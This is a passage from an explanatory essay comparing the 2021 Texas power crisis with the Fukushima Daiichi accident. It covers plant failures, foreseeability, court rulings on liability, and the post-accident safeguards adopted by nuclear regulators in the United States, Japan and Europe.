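By 02:30 the grid was stable, and ERCOT had begun to reconnect customers. But plants kept failing as the cold spread south, and by 19:00 ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of load shedding. It ordered the last customers reconnected at 23:55 on 17 February, about 70 hours after the first cut. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days.

ERCOT had intended the outages to rotate, so that each neighbourhood would lose power only briefly. This required companies to have enough circuits to rotate among. They had to spare hospitals, police stations and other critical users, and to hold back at least 25% of demand for automatic load shedding. At the worst point ERCOT needed to cut as much as 28% of peak demand. If critical users accounted for another 25%, the remaining half of the circuits would have had to bear all the cuts, and each would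 have been off for more than half the time. In practice many companies could not rotate the outages at all. According to King and colleagues, they also switched off more than 1,000 circuits equipped for automatic load shedding, which made those circuits unavailable if the frequency fell again.

The neighbouring grids had similar plant failures but much shorter outages. At their worst moments, southern MISO had lost 40% of its installed capacity and ERCOT 39%. Yet southern MISO's largest cut for lack of power was 700 MW and lasted less than three hours, because MISO and SPP together could import nearly 13,000 MW from further east. More connections would have helped Texas, but probably by less than this comparison suggests. According to FERC and NERC, any extra power sent to ERCOT would probably have left less for MISO and SPP, whose lines were already overloaded.

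### What made the power plants fail

FERC and NERC counted 4,124 outages, partial losses of output and failures to start at 1,045 generating units between 8 and 20 February. Freezing caused 44.2% of them and fuel problems 31.4%. Mechanical and electrical faults caused another 21.1%, and these too became more common as temperatures fell.

These percentages are shares of events across ERCOT, SPP and southern MISO, so a small unit that stopped for an hour counts as much as a large one that stopped for three days, and a unit that failed four times counts four times. ERCOT's *Preliminary Report on Causes of Generator Outages and Derates* (2021) measures the capacity out of service in Texas at 08:00 on 16 February, when the total peaked at 52,037 MW. Weather caused 53% of that lost capacity and fuel problems only 12%.

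| What the figures measure | Freezing or weather | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Events in three grids, 8–20 February | 44% | 31% |
| Megawatts in ERCOT, 08:00 on 16 February | 53% | 12% |
| The same, without outages that began before the first cold-weather notice | 62% | 14% |
| FERC and NERC's megawatts for ERCOT, noon on 16 February, unplanned outages | 60% | 15% |

The last two rows nearly match, so the difference comes mostly from what each organisation counted. Fuel shortages also mattered more outside Texas, and in SPP they caused more failures than freezing did.

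ERCOT's percentages make the weather category look larger than its effect on the power supply, because they treat an iced-up wind turbine as if it would otherwise have run at full power. At noon on 15 February, 18,300 MW of wind capacity was offline. But the wind was weak, and King and colleagues report an estimate that those turbines would have added only about 5,000 MW.

By the same estimate, the sudden increase in outages on the night of 14–15 February came mainly from gas, not wind. Between noon on 14 February and noon on 15 February, the gas-fired capacity out of service rose by 13,000 MW, to 25,000 MW, while the power lost to wind turbine outages fell by about 4,000 MW. Coal lost another 3,000 MW and nuclear 1,300 MW. Wind still produced less than ERCOT had counted on for a winter peak, averaging 3,100 MW during the three days of load shedding instead of 7,070 MW.

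Much of the freezing happened in small parts such as sensing lines, the narrow tubes of standing water through which a power plant measures pressure and water levels. If the water freezes, the instrument gives a false reading, and the control system may shut down a plant that is otherwise working. One Texas coal unit stopped while producing 577 MW because an ice-blocked line falsely indicated too much water in its boiler. In MISO, a frozen 15-centimetre piece of tubing with no insulation or heating cable reduced the output of an 899 MW gas-fired unit and later helped shut it down. FERC and NERC estimate that protecting instruments and turbine blades from ice could have reduced the capacity affected by freezing in ERCOT by 67%.

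### How gas and electricity shortages fed each other

In answers to Congress, ERCOT (2021) described its weather, fuel and frequency categories as directly linked to the cold. The ice had often formed at gas wells rather than power plants. Many wells froze, and others stopped because icy roads kept trucks from collecting their waste water. Some producers closed wells in advance to protect them.

Estimates of the loss vary. FERC and NERC estimate that Texas gas production fell by as much as 70% from its January average. Federal energy statistics cited by King and colleagues show a fall of about 45%, from 21.3 billion cubic feet a day in the week before the worst cold to 11.8 billion on 17 February. King and colleagues also mention a fall of 85%, but that figure covers only 27 processing plants in one region, the Permian Basin.

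Gas sites run on electricity, so load shedding could deepen the shortage. If every 1,000 MW of cuts stopped gas equipment that supplied 200 MW of generation, ERCOT would have to cut another 200 MW. That would remove another 40 MW of generation, and so on, for total cuts of 1,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 1,250 MW.

Most of the gas facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed had no protection from load shedding. The transmission company Oncor began the emergency with 35 gas sites on its list of customers exempt from load shedding, and had added another 168 by the end. Its chief executive said that not all the critical sites had registered. King and colleagues also found that 67 locations in the fuel supply chain of power plants had enrolled in ERCOT's emergency programme, which pays customers to reduce their demand when power is short. ERCOT activated that programme at 00:15, more than an hour before load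 shedding began. The operators of at least five of these locations later told their utility that the sites were critical to the gas supply.

The size of this feedback is unknown because ice and fallen trees were also bringing down power lines. In its summary of the inquiry, FERC (2021) attributes 21.5% of the lost gas production to power cuts of all kinds and 43.3% to freezing and other weather problems. The timing also suggests that load shedding made the gas shortage worse but did not start it. Gas suppliers had announced restrictions as early as 9 February. Of the gas-fired units that had fuel problems during the freeze, 60% had their first by the end of 14 February, before ERCOT had cut off any customers. Power cuts caused 18% of the lost gas production on the gas industry's day that began that morning, and only a few percentage points more on 17 February, after two days of load shedding.

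High prices could not fix the shortage in time. Gas normally sold for much less than $10 per million British thermal units, but the price rose above $400 at Texas trading points during the freeze. Producers that could still deliver made large profits, but those with frozen wells and blocked roads had no quick way to produce more.

### Plants that failed within their own rating

FERC and NERC's worst finding for plant owners was that in 81% of freeze-related outages, the air was still warmer than the unit's stated minimum operating temperature. The units involved had a combined capacity of about 63,000 MW across the three grids.

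The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi was far higher than the one assumed in the plant's permit. The Texas grid also faced demand and outages well beyond ERCOT's most severe scenario, but most of the individual plant failures happened in conditions that the owners had said the plants could handle.

Some of these plants would have failed a few hours later anyway. At about half of the units with freeze-related outages, the temperature fell below the unit's rating at some point during the storm, sometimes after the unit had already stopped. The other half failed even though the temperature never fell that low. A more severe forecast or a colder official standard would not have helped those units unless someone had also checked that the equipment met its existing rating.

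Owners can partly defend their ratings because these often covered only air temperature, while the storm also brought wind and freezing rain. Wind carries heat away from a pipe faster, although it cannot make the pipe colder than the surrounding air. Suppose a heating cable can just keep a pipe at 0 °C when the air is at −15 °C. If wind or wet insulation increases the heat loss by half, the same cable can protect the pipe only down to −10 °C. The plant would then fail 5 °C above its rating, even with the cable working as designed.

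This explanation is more convincing for Houston than for Dallas. In Houston, the wind averaged 31 kilometres an hour on the coldest day of the 2021 freeze, compared with 21 on the coldest day of the 1989 freeze. In Dallas it averaged 11, compared with 26 in 1989. FERC and NERC conclude that winds in 2021 were generally no more extreme than in earlier freezes, except along the Gulf coast. An owner who left wind out of a rating had therefore ignored a normal part of Texas cold spells.

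King and colleagues made a similar comparison for randomly selected thermal plants, using reconstructed temperatures, and also found plants that had failed above their stated minimum. They warn that their method does not account for wind, humidity or ice, and that it uses the temperature at the nearest point on a coarse grid, which may differ from the temperature at the plant. These uncertainties could affect individual cases, but they are unlikely to explain a figure as high as 81%.

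The ratings and declarations ERCOT received before the storm poorly predicted which plants would keep running. About 82% of the companies that had declared their plants ready for winter had at least one unit that stopped or lost output because of freezing.

### The number of deaths

Most of the storm's deaths were connected to the power cuts. Some people died of hypothermia in their homes, and others died of carbon monoxide poisoning or in house fires while trying to keep warm. The cold and the loss of power also made existing illnesses worse. More than 14 million people received orders to boil their water, because pipes had burst and water pressure had fallen.

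The official death count rose as the state reviewed more deaths. An early count from the Texas Department of State Health Services was 125, according to FOX 26 Houston's *ERCOT report blames ‘weather-related issues’ for February power crisis*. FERC and NERC used a July 2021 news count of at least 210. The department's final count, published at the end of 2021, was 246 deaths, nearly two-thirds of them from hypothermia.

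The true number may be much higher, because the official count includes only deaths that someone linked to the storm. A doctor may record a fatal heart attack in an unheated house as just a heart attack. In May 2021, BuzzFeed News estimated that about 700 more people than expected died in Texas during the week of the storm, with a range of 426 to 978. It based the expected number on earlier years and allowed for COVID-19. Even the low end is well above the final official count, but the estimate cannot separate deaths caused by the power cuts from those that would have happened in the cold anyway.

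## Could the tsunami and the freeze have been foreseen?

Years before a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi, seismologists had described one large enough to do so, and Texas had already been through a freeze about as cold as the one in 2021. Courts in both places have mostly found that no one had to act on that knowledge, though often for reasons that have little to do with whether the events could be foreseen.

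Japanese engineers call the conditions that a design assumes its *sotei*, and anything outside those assumptions *soteigai*. Both words filled the Japanese press after March 2011, usually as an excuse or an accusation. In Japan SPOTLIGHT's *Assumptions & the Unforeseen* (2012), Tomio Kinoshita, a professor emeritus of Kyoto University, objects to both uses. Designers make assumptions because they are uncertain, so any competent designer expects that some will prove wrong. He finds it more useful to ask why an event ended up outside the assumptions, and gives five reasons:

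- It seemed too improbable, like a meteorite hitting a reactor.
- Most specialists thought it unlikely, although a minority disagreed.
- Designers knew it could happen but traded it off against something else, usually cost.
- They sensed that it could happen but were overconfident.
- Nobody noticed it, through lack of imagination or too much reliance on others.

Kinoshita classifies the omission of a magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami above 10 metres under minority views, and the omission of a long blackout under overconfidence. The table extends his scheme to the other main omissions at Fukushima and to Texas.

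| What designers or planners left out | Closest reason | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| A magnitude 9 earthquake off Japan | Minority view | A few researchers had raised it, without precise data |
| Flooding from a smaller earthquake at the trench | Trade-off | TEPCO calculated it in 2008, then asked for more study |
| A long station blackout | Overconfidence | The guideline assumed quick repairs |
| Flooded generators and switchgear in basements | Never noticed | The layout reportedly came from an American design that guarded against tornadoes |
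| Texas cold worse than in 2011 | Overconfidence | The 1989 freeze had been colder |
| Ice in unprotected instruments | Trade-off | Owners paid every year for protection they rarely needed |
| Power cuts at gas sites | Never noticed | Utilities relied on gas companies to register critical sites |

Some of these placements are debatable, especially that of the smaller earthquake at the trench, which would probably count as a minority view under Kinoshita's scheme. But when the civil engineers' society surveyed specialists in 2004, the seismologists, who were best placed to judge, narrowly favored the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench. They gave it an average weight of 0.6, against 0.4 for the view that it could not happen off Fukushima. Most of the Texas plants that froze did so at temperatures their owners had said they could handle, so those failures were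 inside the *sotei* and do not belong in the table.

### The case that Fukushima was preventable

In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Acton and Hibbs (2012) argue that TEPCO and its regulator, NISA, had fallen behind international practice in assessing tsunami risk. They cite the neglected evidence of huge past tsunamis, the 2008 simulations and NISA's failure to review TEPCO's modelling.

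Acton and Hibbs say only that it is "conceivable" that TEPCO would have predicted a massive tsunami if it had followed better practice. They are much more confident that the plant would have survived one if TEPCO had upgraded it to the best standards of the time. That would have meant putting emergency power on higher ground or in watertight bunkers, making the connections to the safety systems watertight, and either protecting the seawater pumps better or adding another way to remove heat.

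Their main evidence is a 1999 flood at the Blayais nuclear plant in France, after which European operators strengthened their defences against extreme external events. Japanese operators knew about the flood. Its lesson didn't depend on earthquake science, so an engineer who thought the government seismologists were wrong could still have learned that water can get into a nuclear plant and disable several systems at once.

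The tsunami also grew unusually large at the plant. More than about 10 kilometres offshore, the largest wave was about 6 metres high, but earlier waves reflecting off the coast reinforced it until it exceeded 13 metres. Acton and Hibbs point out that specialists understood this effect and had predicted it, so it does not explain the low estimates.

A commission of the Japanese parliament went further in 2012, calling the accident a "manmade disaster" and blaming collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. But "preventable" can mean that better engineering would have stopped the accident, or that particular people broke a duty by not providing it, and the courts had to decide whether the second was true.

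### The criminal trial

Prosecutors declined to charge anyone, but a citizens' review panel voted twice to overrule them, according to *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, an article by the anti-nuclear group CNIC. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted three former executives on a charge of professional negligence causing 44 deaths during or after the evacuation and injuries to 13 people in the hydrogen explosions.

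Under Japanese law, how clearly a defendant must have foreseen a danger depends on what he should have done about it. *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025), law professor Masahide Maeda's commentary on the final ruling, shows how much this shaped the trial. The prosecuting lawyers argued that TEPCO should have shut the plant down until it had protection, not that it could have finished a sea wall in time. The judges therefore asked whether the executives had enough warning to justify a shutdown, a far more drastic step than moving switchgear.

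The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the verdict in January 2023. The High Court reasoned that a high degree of foreseeability was required because shutting down a plant is a serious decision for a company legally required to supply electricity. The executives needed to be aware of a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami higher than the plant's 10-metre ground level, and the court did not accept that the 2002 evaluation had made them aware of one. The Supreme Court made the acquittals of two of the men final on 5 March 2025. The third, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died the previous October.

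News reports often put the outcome more broadly. Newsday, for example, reported that the court found that a tsunami of the size that hit the plant was unforeseeable. The judges had asked whether any tsunami above 10 metres was foreseeable, which was easier for the prosecution to prove, and still found the evidence insufficient. They noted that the seismologists had offered no positive proof that such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima, that the government's earthquake research body had given the forecast a low reliability grade, and that disaster planners had not fully adopted it.

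Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the result but suggested that the prosecution had chosen the wrong charge. He thought TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the government, and that prosecutors might have been able to build a negligence case on its failure to do so. Reporting the calculation takes almost no effort, so by the court's reasoning it should have required much less certainty than a shutdown.

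### Would a sea wall have worked?

Thousands of residents sued the state as well as TEPCO, arguing that the responsible minister should have ordered the company to protect the plant. In September 2020 the Sendai High Court agreed, ruling that by the end of 2002 the minister could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level, and should have acted by the end of 2006.

On 17 June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned that judgment by three votes to one without deciding whether the tsunami was foreseeable. The official translation in the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgments of the Supreme Court* (2022) shows that the majority asked only whether an order would have prevented the accident. Their reasoning runs as follows:

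1. If the minister had issued an order, TEPCO would probably have built a sea wall to stop the tsunami calculated in 2008.
2. That tsunami topped the 10-metre ground from the south-east but not from the east, so the wall would have concentrated on the south-east side.
3. The real tsunami came over the east side too. It was up to about 5.5 metres deep around the main buildings, compared with at most 2.6 metres in the calculation.
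4. The wall would therefore probably have let in a great deal of water, and a similar accident could well have followed.

The first step, the assumption that TEPCO would have built a wall and nothing else, is the weakest. The majority assumed this because the Japanese industry's method before 2011 was to keep water off the site. Justice Mamoru Miura objected in his dissent that no law or guideline prescribed this method. A wall takes years to build, and in the meantime the company would have needed watertight doors and seals to protect its emergency power. It could have installed those long before March 2011 if the order had come by July 2003, when he thought it was due. In his view, the majority judged what a competent regulator could have required by what a neglectful industry had done.

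Justice Hiroyuki Kanno, who voted with the majority, called both TEPCO and the state "excessively slow". But he compared the case to a medical accident that might have been prevented by a device no other hospital used, and said nobody would be liable for such an accident. Fukutake writes in *Supreme Court Ruling Rejects National Government Responsibility for Fukushima Evacuees* that the Tokai Daini and Hamaoka plants had already made some buildings and equipment rooms watertight. If this is right, Kanno's comparison fails, because other plants were already using the equivalent of the device. Fukutake represented some of the evacuees, however, and so has a side in the dispute.

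It is harder to say whether watertight doors would have been enough. Miura's argument is convincing for a building behind Unit 4, where the 2008 calculation gave a depth of close to 5 metres, but less so for the reactors further north. The calculation gave less than a metre at Unit 1 and about 1.5 metres at the entrances to Unit 3's turbine building, where the water actually reached 4 to 5 metres. Doors designed for those calculated depths, even with a generous margin, might have leaked or given way, and air intakes above the expected water level would have stayed open. Still, the buildings' walls and pillars showed no tsunami damage, and a partly effective wall outside would have lowered the water level.

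Kusano asked what would have happened if the earthquake had been only as large as the seismologists predicted, and concluded that the reactors would probably have survived without any new protection. The seismologists had modelled their prediction on the 1896 earthquake, which shook the land only moderately, so the power lines should have held, and the water would have left much of the equipment that distributes their electricity undamaged. But he admitted he was "filled with horror" at how much the reactors' survival depended on luck. Unit 3, for example, was taking grid power through Unit 2 on the day of the actual earthquake only because of construction work.

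If Kusano is right, the flood that TEPCO calculated in 2008 would not necessarily have melted any fuel. That weakens the claim that the company knew it was facing a meltdown. The calculation is still not reassuring, because most of the plant's emergency generators fail in the same analysis.

Lower courts have followed the 2022 ruling. In January 2024, the Tokyo High Court held that the state was not liable whether or not the tsunami was foreseeable, according to a Ministry of Justice summary. The court also held that nobody could have foreseen that a repeat of the Jogan earthquake of 869 would cause a tsunami higher than the site. Supreme Court decisions made eight high court judgments from 2023 and 2024 final on 22 January 2026, according to a list from Japan's education ministry (2026).

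TEPCO still has to pay damages because Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable regardless of fault, so the awards against it don't show what it could have foreseen. In September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 of 221 plaintiffs and again cleared the state, according to Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). On 28 October the Tokyo District Court awarded 63 million yen to 212 residents, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상* (2026).

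### The 13-trillion-yen award and its reversal

Shareholders sued TEPCO's former directors on the company's behalf, so the case centered on the directors' duty of care to the company. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, or about $94 billion at the exchange rate in *Japan court holds utility execs liable for Fukushima crisis* (Yamaguchi, 2022). Compensation to victims made up 7.0834 trillion yen of the total, decontamination 4.6226 trillion and decommissioning 1.615 trillion.

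The judges found the 2002 evaluation reliable enough that the directors had a duty to act. The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) quotes the judges' finding that four directors "fundamentally lacked an awareness of the need for safety". The court found that a fifth director had also breached his duty, but only from about July 2010, which was too late for it to be confident that he could have prevented the accident.

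The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025. In its judgment, which Courts of Japan publishes, the court weighed the enormous harm of a nuclear accident against TEPCO's duty to supply power. The two Fukushima plants had generated the equivalent of about 23% of the electricity demand in TEPCO's area. Under the court's test, directors have to act once a tsunami is foreseeable enough to create a duty to prevent the accident. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge accepted that TEPCO should have respected the government's evaluation but ruled that the evaluation was not enough to require prompt construction work. The shareholders' lawyer said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

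The judgment also records that, before the seismologists published in 2002, the disaster management section of the Cabinet Office objected that authorities should not invest heavily because of an earthquake that had never been seen in that area. The section would have preferred no publication at all, but accepted one with a warning about the limits of the data.

| Proceeding | What the court had to decide | Result |
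|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | Did the executives, beyond reasonable doubt, have enough warning to be obliged to shut the plant down? | No (2019, 2023, final in 2025) |
| Residents against the state | Would an order from the minister have prevented the accident? | No (2022) |
| Shareholders against directors | Was the tsunami foreseeable enough to oblige directors to act? | Yes (2022), then no (2025) |
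| Residents against TEPCO | Did the accident cause the damage? | Yes, in many cases |

None of these courts had to decide what a prudent engineer would have done, which is a lower standard. A prudent engineer would build flood protection that is worth its price, even without believing that a flood will come. In 2004 a TEPCO subsidiary estimated that a 10-metre tsunami would hit Unit 4 slightly less often than once in 100,000 years. That frequency was almost certainly far too low, but even using it, and taking the district court's $94 billion as the cost of the accident, the expected loss is $94 billion / 100,000, or about $940,000 a year.

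By that estimate, a large sea wall would have been hard to justify. But Synolakis and Kânoğlu put the cost of placing generators higher up at hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the move would have paid for itself within about a year if it worked. If such a tsunami came once every 1,000 years, the expected loss would be $94 million a year, and even major construction might have been worthwhile. So a director could reasonably have doubted the 2002 evaluation and still had good reason to buy the cheaper protection.

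### How rare was the Texas cold?

For Texas, much of the question can be answered from the weather record. In *How unprecedented was the February 2021 Texas cold snap?*, Doss-Gollin, Farnham and colleagues (2021) used reconstructed temperatures going back to 1950 to estimate how much heating Texans would have needed if earlier cold spells had struck the present population. For each place, they measured how far the temperature fell below a comfortable indoor level, then weighted the results by current population. The weighting matters because a freeze affects the grid far more over Houston and Dallas than over empty ranchland.

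Researchers found that Texas had lower temperatures and higher heating demand per person in December 1989 than in February 2021. Cold spells in 1951 and 1983 came close.

The region had two events at least as severe as 2021 in about 71 years, including 2021 itself, which gives a rough return period of 35 years. With only two events the uncertainty is large, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 10 to 290 years. Counting the two near misses as well gives four events, or one about every 18 years. These figures describe the region as a whole, and the cold was rarer in some places than in others. An event with a 35-year return period has about a one in four chance of happening in any given decade.

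The method measures the need for heat, not the load on the grid, which depends partly on how many homes have electric heating. It also treats all the years since 1950 alike, which assumes a stable climate. Warming should make such freezes rarer, but *Linking Arctic variability and change with extreme winter weather in the United States* (Cohen et al., 2021) connects changes in the Arctic with a stretching of the polar vortex that can send cold air south, as happened in February 2021. Scientists still dispute how strong this effect is. A planner in 2020 could not have used either possibility to rule out another freeze like the one in 1989.

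### Who was legally responsible in Texas

Texas courts have rarely considered whether the freeze could have been foreseen, because most claims failed before reaching that question. In June 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held by five votes to four that ERCOT, the grid operator, has sovereign immunity, which shields the state from most lawsuits. The ruling blocked claims for damages against ERCOT, regardless of what it had known about the cold.

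Thousands of residents also sued power companies. In December 2023 an appeals court in Houston dismissed the claims against generating companies, ruling that wholesale generators owe retail customers no legal duty to keep producing. Texas had split generation from retail sales when it opened its market to competition, so the companies whose plants froze had no direct relationship with the people who lost heat. Residents sued the companies that own the wires separately, mainly over how they had carried out the load shedding. In June 2025 the state Supreme Court dismissed the nuisance claims against those companies and found the allegations of gross negligence inadequate, but allowed the residents to rewrite the gross negligence allegations.

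In a separate case about money rather than injuries, the same court in June 2024 upheld the regulator's orders that had kept the wholesale price at $9,000 per megawatt-hour during the emergency. An owner in Texas could have ignored every recommendation made since 1989 and still won on the question of duty, whereas Japanese judges had to consider the seismologists' report.

### Warnings that did not come true

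Anyone who searches the archives after a disaster will find a warning, and will notice it over the others because it came true. If planners in 2002 had a hundred warnings as serious as the one about the trench, and no way to tell which mattered, it would be unfair to blame them for neglecting that one.

A full test would need a list of every comparable warning, and the High Court's judgment contains part of one. In March 2003 the government's earthquake researchers graded 18 of their forecasts for earthquakes at plate boundaries from A (high reliability) to D (low). The forecast for the trench received a C for location and a C for probability. Five of the 18 got a C for location, and seven got a C or D for probability. The two forecasts for great earthquakes off south-western Japan got all As, but neither had come true by March 2011. A planner who followed the grades would have given priority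 to the south-west.

Most warnings of this kind also do not come true within a short period, even when they are correct. The seismologists gave a 20% chance in 30 years for the whole trench, which is about 6% over the eight and a half years between that forecast and the disaster. With ten independent warnings of the same strength, the chance that none came true in that time would be roughly even.

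This is a good argument against shutting down a plant after every such warning, and a fair defence against a criminal charge. It is a much weaker argument against cheap protection, which can be worth buying even if nine in ten warnings are false alarms. A low reliability grade also means the data were limited, so the real danger could have been higher than the forecast as well as lower.

The better evidence against the hindsight objection is what people did before they knew the outcome. On 10 June 2008 TEPCO's engineers told the deputy head of its nuclear division that the company could not ignore the 2002 evaluation, although their main concern was getting through the regulator's review. Other informed companies disagreed about whether to plan for the earthquake it described. The engineers' briefing noted that the owner of Tokai Daini was already planning on the basis of the evaluation,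 while Tohoku Electric, which owned Onagawa, thought it did not need to and intended to consult experts on that view.

The objection has less force in Texas. The warning about winter rested on two freezes, in 1989 and 2011, that had already forced ERCOT to cut off customers, rather than on a disputed theory or a ninth-century chronicle. Texas did have false alarms too. ERCOT declared an emergency twice in the summer heat of August 2019 without having to cut off customers, and nine winters passed after 2011 without load shedding.

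## How are nuclear plants now protected beyond the design basis?

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan no longer let plant owners decide whether to add cheap protection against an uncertain flood. After Fukushima, they raised the design basis by making owners recalculate the earthquakes and floods that their plants must withstand. They also made owners prepare to keep the fuel cool after a larger event, whatever its cause. A higher design basis would have saved Fukushima Daiichi only if somebody had estimated the wave height roughly correctly. Preparing to cool the fuel doesn't require a forecast of the wave, but the necessary pumps, generators and people must survive it.

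According to the Center for Progressive Reform's summary, an NRC task force that reviewed the accident in 2011 identified the flaws that the remedies address. Planners can choose the wrong design-basis event, and their methods differ from plant to plant. A design basis also gives them little reason to plan for anything worse. The task force therefore called mitigation, the layer of defence that remains once an event exceeds the design basis, "an essential element of adequate protection".

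Even a careful estimate of the largest possible tsunami may later be revised upward. After 2011, Chubu Electric built a 22-metre sea wall at its Hamaoka plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The company's slides for the regulator, *プレート間地震の津波評価について* (2024), put the largest tsunami from an earthquake in the nearby Nankai Trough at 22.7 metres. A higher wall would hold back that tsunami, but the estimate could rise again, and water that topped the wall would still flood whatever stood behind it.

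### Design extension conditions

The IAEA added design extension conditions to its reactor design standard in 2012. These are accidents that designers must plan for even though they are worse than the design-basis accidents, often because more equipment has failed. Some, such as a station blackout, stop short of serious fuel damage. In others, the core has already melted, and the designer has to show that the containment will hold.

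The rules for analysing design extension conditions are looser than those for design-basis accidents. For a design-basis accident, analysts make deliberately pessimistic assumptions and suppose that one further component fails, while for a design extension condition they may use their best estimate of how the plant would behave. The analysis must still show that people outside the plant would need protection only in a limited area and for a limited time.

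For a blackout, the analyst assumes that the grid and the emergency diesel generators have failed, then has to show that other equipment, such as an air-cooled generator in another building, can cool the core. The IAEA wants this equipment to be as independent as practicable of the equipment that has already failed. The generator that survived at Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 6 had this independence more or less by accident.

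Somebody still has to list the conditions, so any combination that nobody thinks of is left out. In that respect the category is a second, outer design basis. A 2016 revision partly addresses this by requiring the equipment that prevents a large release to have enough margin to survive natural hazards above the design level, though it does not specify how far above.

### FLEX, step by step

The American approach starts from the loss of a function. In March 2012 the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, at every reactor on the site at once and for an indefinite time. The order did not say what the cause would be. The industry named its response FLEX, for diverse and flexible coping strategies, and divided it into three steps:

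1. **Installed equipment.** A pump driven by the reactor's own steam keeps water flowing, and batteries power the gauges and valves. Operators switch off everything on the batteries that they can do without, which may stretch a few hours of charge to eight or more.
2. **Portable equipment on the site.** Crews tow a diesel generator and a diesel pump out of storage. The generator plugs into a prepared socket and recharges the batteries before they run out. The pump draws on a tank, a lake or the sea and takes over when the steam-driven pump can no longer run.
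3. **Equipment from regional centres.** Two depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, hold more pumps and generators and are meant to get them to any American plant within 24 hours. Some of the generators are large enough to run the plant's permanent cooling pumps.

A site with two reactors keeps three sets of the main portable equipment, and a site with three reactors keeps four. Each set can connect at two places, in case debris or water blocks one. The hoses and plugs are standardised so that a plant can borrow equipment from neighbouring plants.

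Several delays at Fukushima, such as the search for usable batteries, occurred because the plant lacked such arrangements. FLEX would have made much of that improvisation unnecessary.

FLEX might still have failed at Units 1 and 2, because its first step relies on batteries and switchgear that the tsunami flooded within minutes. Under the industry's planning guidance, plants assume that permanent equipment inside a robust building survives, and they judge robustness largely by their existing design basis. The first step therefore still depends on the flood staying below the height the plant was designed for, and only the later steps are independent of what caused the blackout.

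### Which flood must the pumps survive?

In 2012, the NRC asked American plant owners to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with current methods and data. Many of the results were higher than the original design basis. Bloomberg reviewed the owners' correspondence with the NRC in 2019 and counted 54 plants, out of about 60, that were not designed for the flood risk they faced. For most of them, the excess included intense local rain, which is usually a much smaller threat than a tsunami.

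The NRC's staff then drafted a permanent rule to replace the 2012 order. Their December 2016 draft would have required owners to protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards, but the commissioners removed that requirement in January 2019 by three votes to two. The final rule on mitigating beyond-design-basis events, section 50.155 of the NRC's regulations, took effect that September. It requires owners to keep the FLEX strategies, train staff and maintain the equipment, but the equipment needs reasonable protection only against natural events as large as those in the plant's original design basis.

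The majority relied on the NRC's restrictions on imposing new requirements on existing plants. Unless a requirement is necessary for adequate protection, the commission has to show that it would improve safety substantially and by enough to justify the cost. The majority did not think a general requirement passed that test and preferred to address the new hazard figures site by site. Many owners had already adapted their strategies to the higher figures, so a rule would have changed little at those plants.

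Commissioner Jeff Baran, who dissented, called the outcome "nonsensical". The equipment is meant for events beyond the design basis, yet the rule lets owners store it where such an event could destroy it. If the old design flood is 5 metres and the new estimate is 6, a shed at 5.2 metres complies. A 6-metre flood would disable both the plant's own generators and the portable ones in the shed, which is the kind of common-cause failure FLEX was meant to prevent.

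Baran had the stronger engineering argument. The majority's case-by-case approach can produce the same protection at a given site, but it leaves the result to negotiation, and an owner who improves a storage building voluntarily is less obliged to maintain the improvement. The majority's concern about cost is more persuasive for a plant whose new estimate exceeds the old one by a few centimetres of rainwater, but a rule could have exempted such cases.

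Plants still work under the 2019 text, but the framework around it is changing. An executive order in May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and the main result is the licensing proposal of July 2026. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal's lighter treatment of beyond-design-basis events is meant for those that need attention but do not justify safety-grade equipment. FLEX already largely works this way, since its pumps and generators are commercial models.

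The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said that the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", but it is uncertain how the wider revision will affect the mitigation rule. In December 2025 the NRC proposed an expiry date for a related requirement, its aircraft assessment rule, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO*. That rule requires designers of new reactors to study the impact of a large airliner, which the NRC classes as a beyond-design-basis event.

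### Japan's standards and Europe's stress tests

Japan adopted both remedies at once, in standards that took effect in July 2013. They apply to existing plants as well as new ones, so an owner must satisfy the new regulator, the NRA, before restarting a reactor. The owner must recalculate the largest earthquake and tsunami for the site, with allowances for uncertainty, and protect the plant against them. It must also equip the plant for severe accidents, with equipment such as power trucks, pump trucks and filters for vented gas. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that 15 reactors had resumed operation by September 2026, out of the 54 Japan had before the accident.

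European governments began by examining their plants rather than setting a new standard. In the stress tests of 2011 and 2012, operators in the European Union, Switzerland and Ukraine had to assume that their lines of defence failed one after another, however unlikely that was, and calculate how long the fuel would stay cool at each stage. They also looked for cliff edges, such as the water level at which the last generator stops. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries then checked those reviews.

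The method identifies weak points and the hours available at each, without requiring an estimate of how often the flood comes. It included no means of compelling anyone to fix them, so that remained up to national regulators. France's regulator went furthest, requiring a "hardened core" at every plant, a small set of pumps, generators and controls that must work after an earthquake about 50% stronger than the one the rest of the plant is designed for. This raises the design basis only for the few functions that prevent a large release, which costs far less than strengthening everything.

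### The data fraud at Hamaoka

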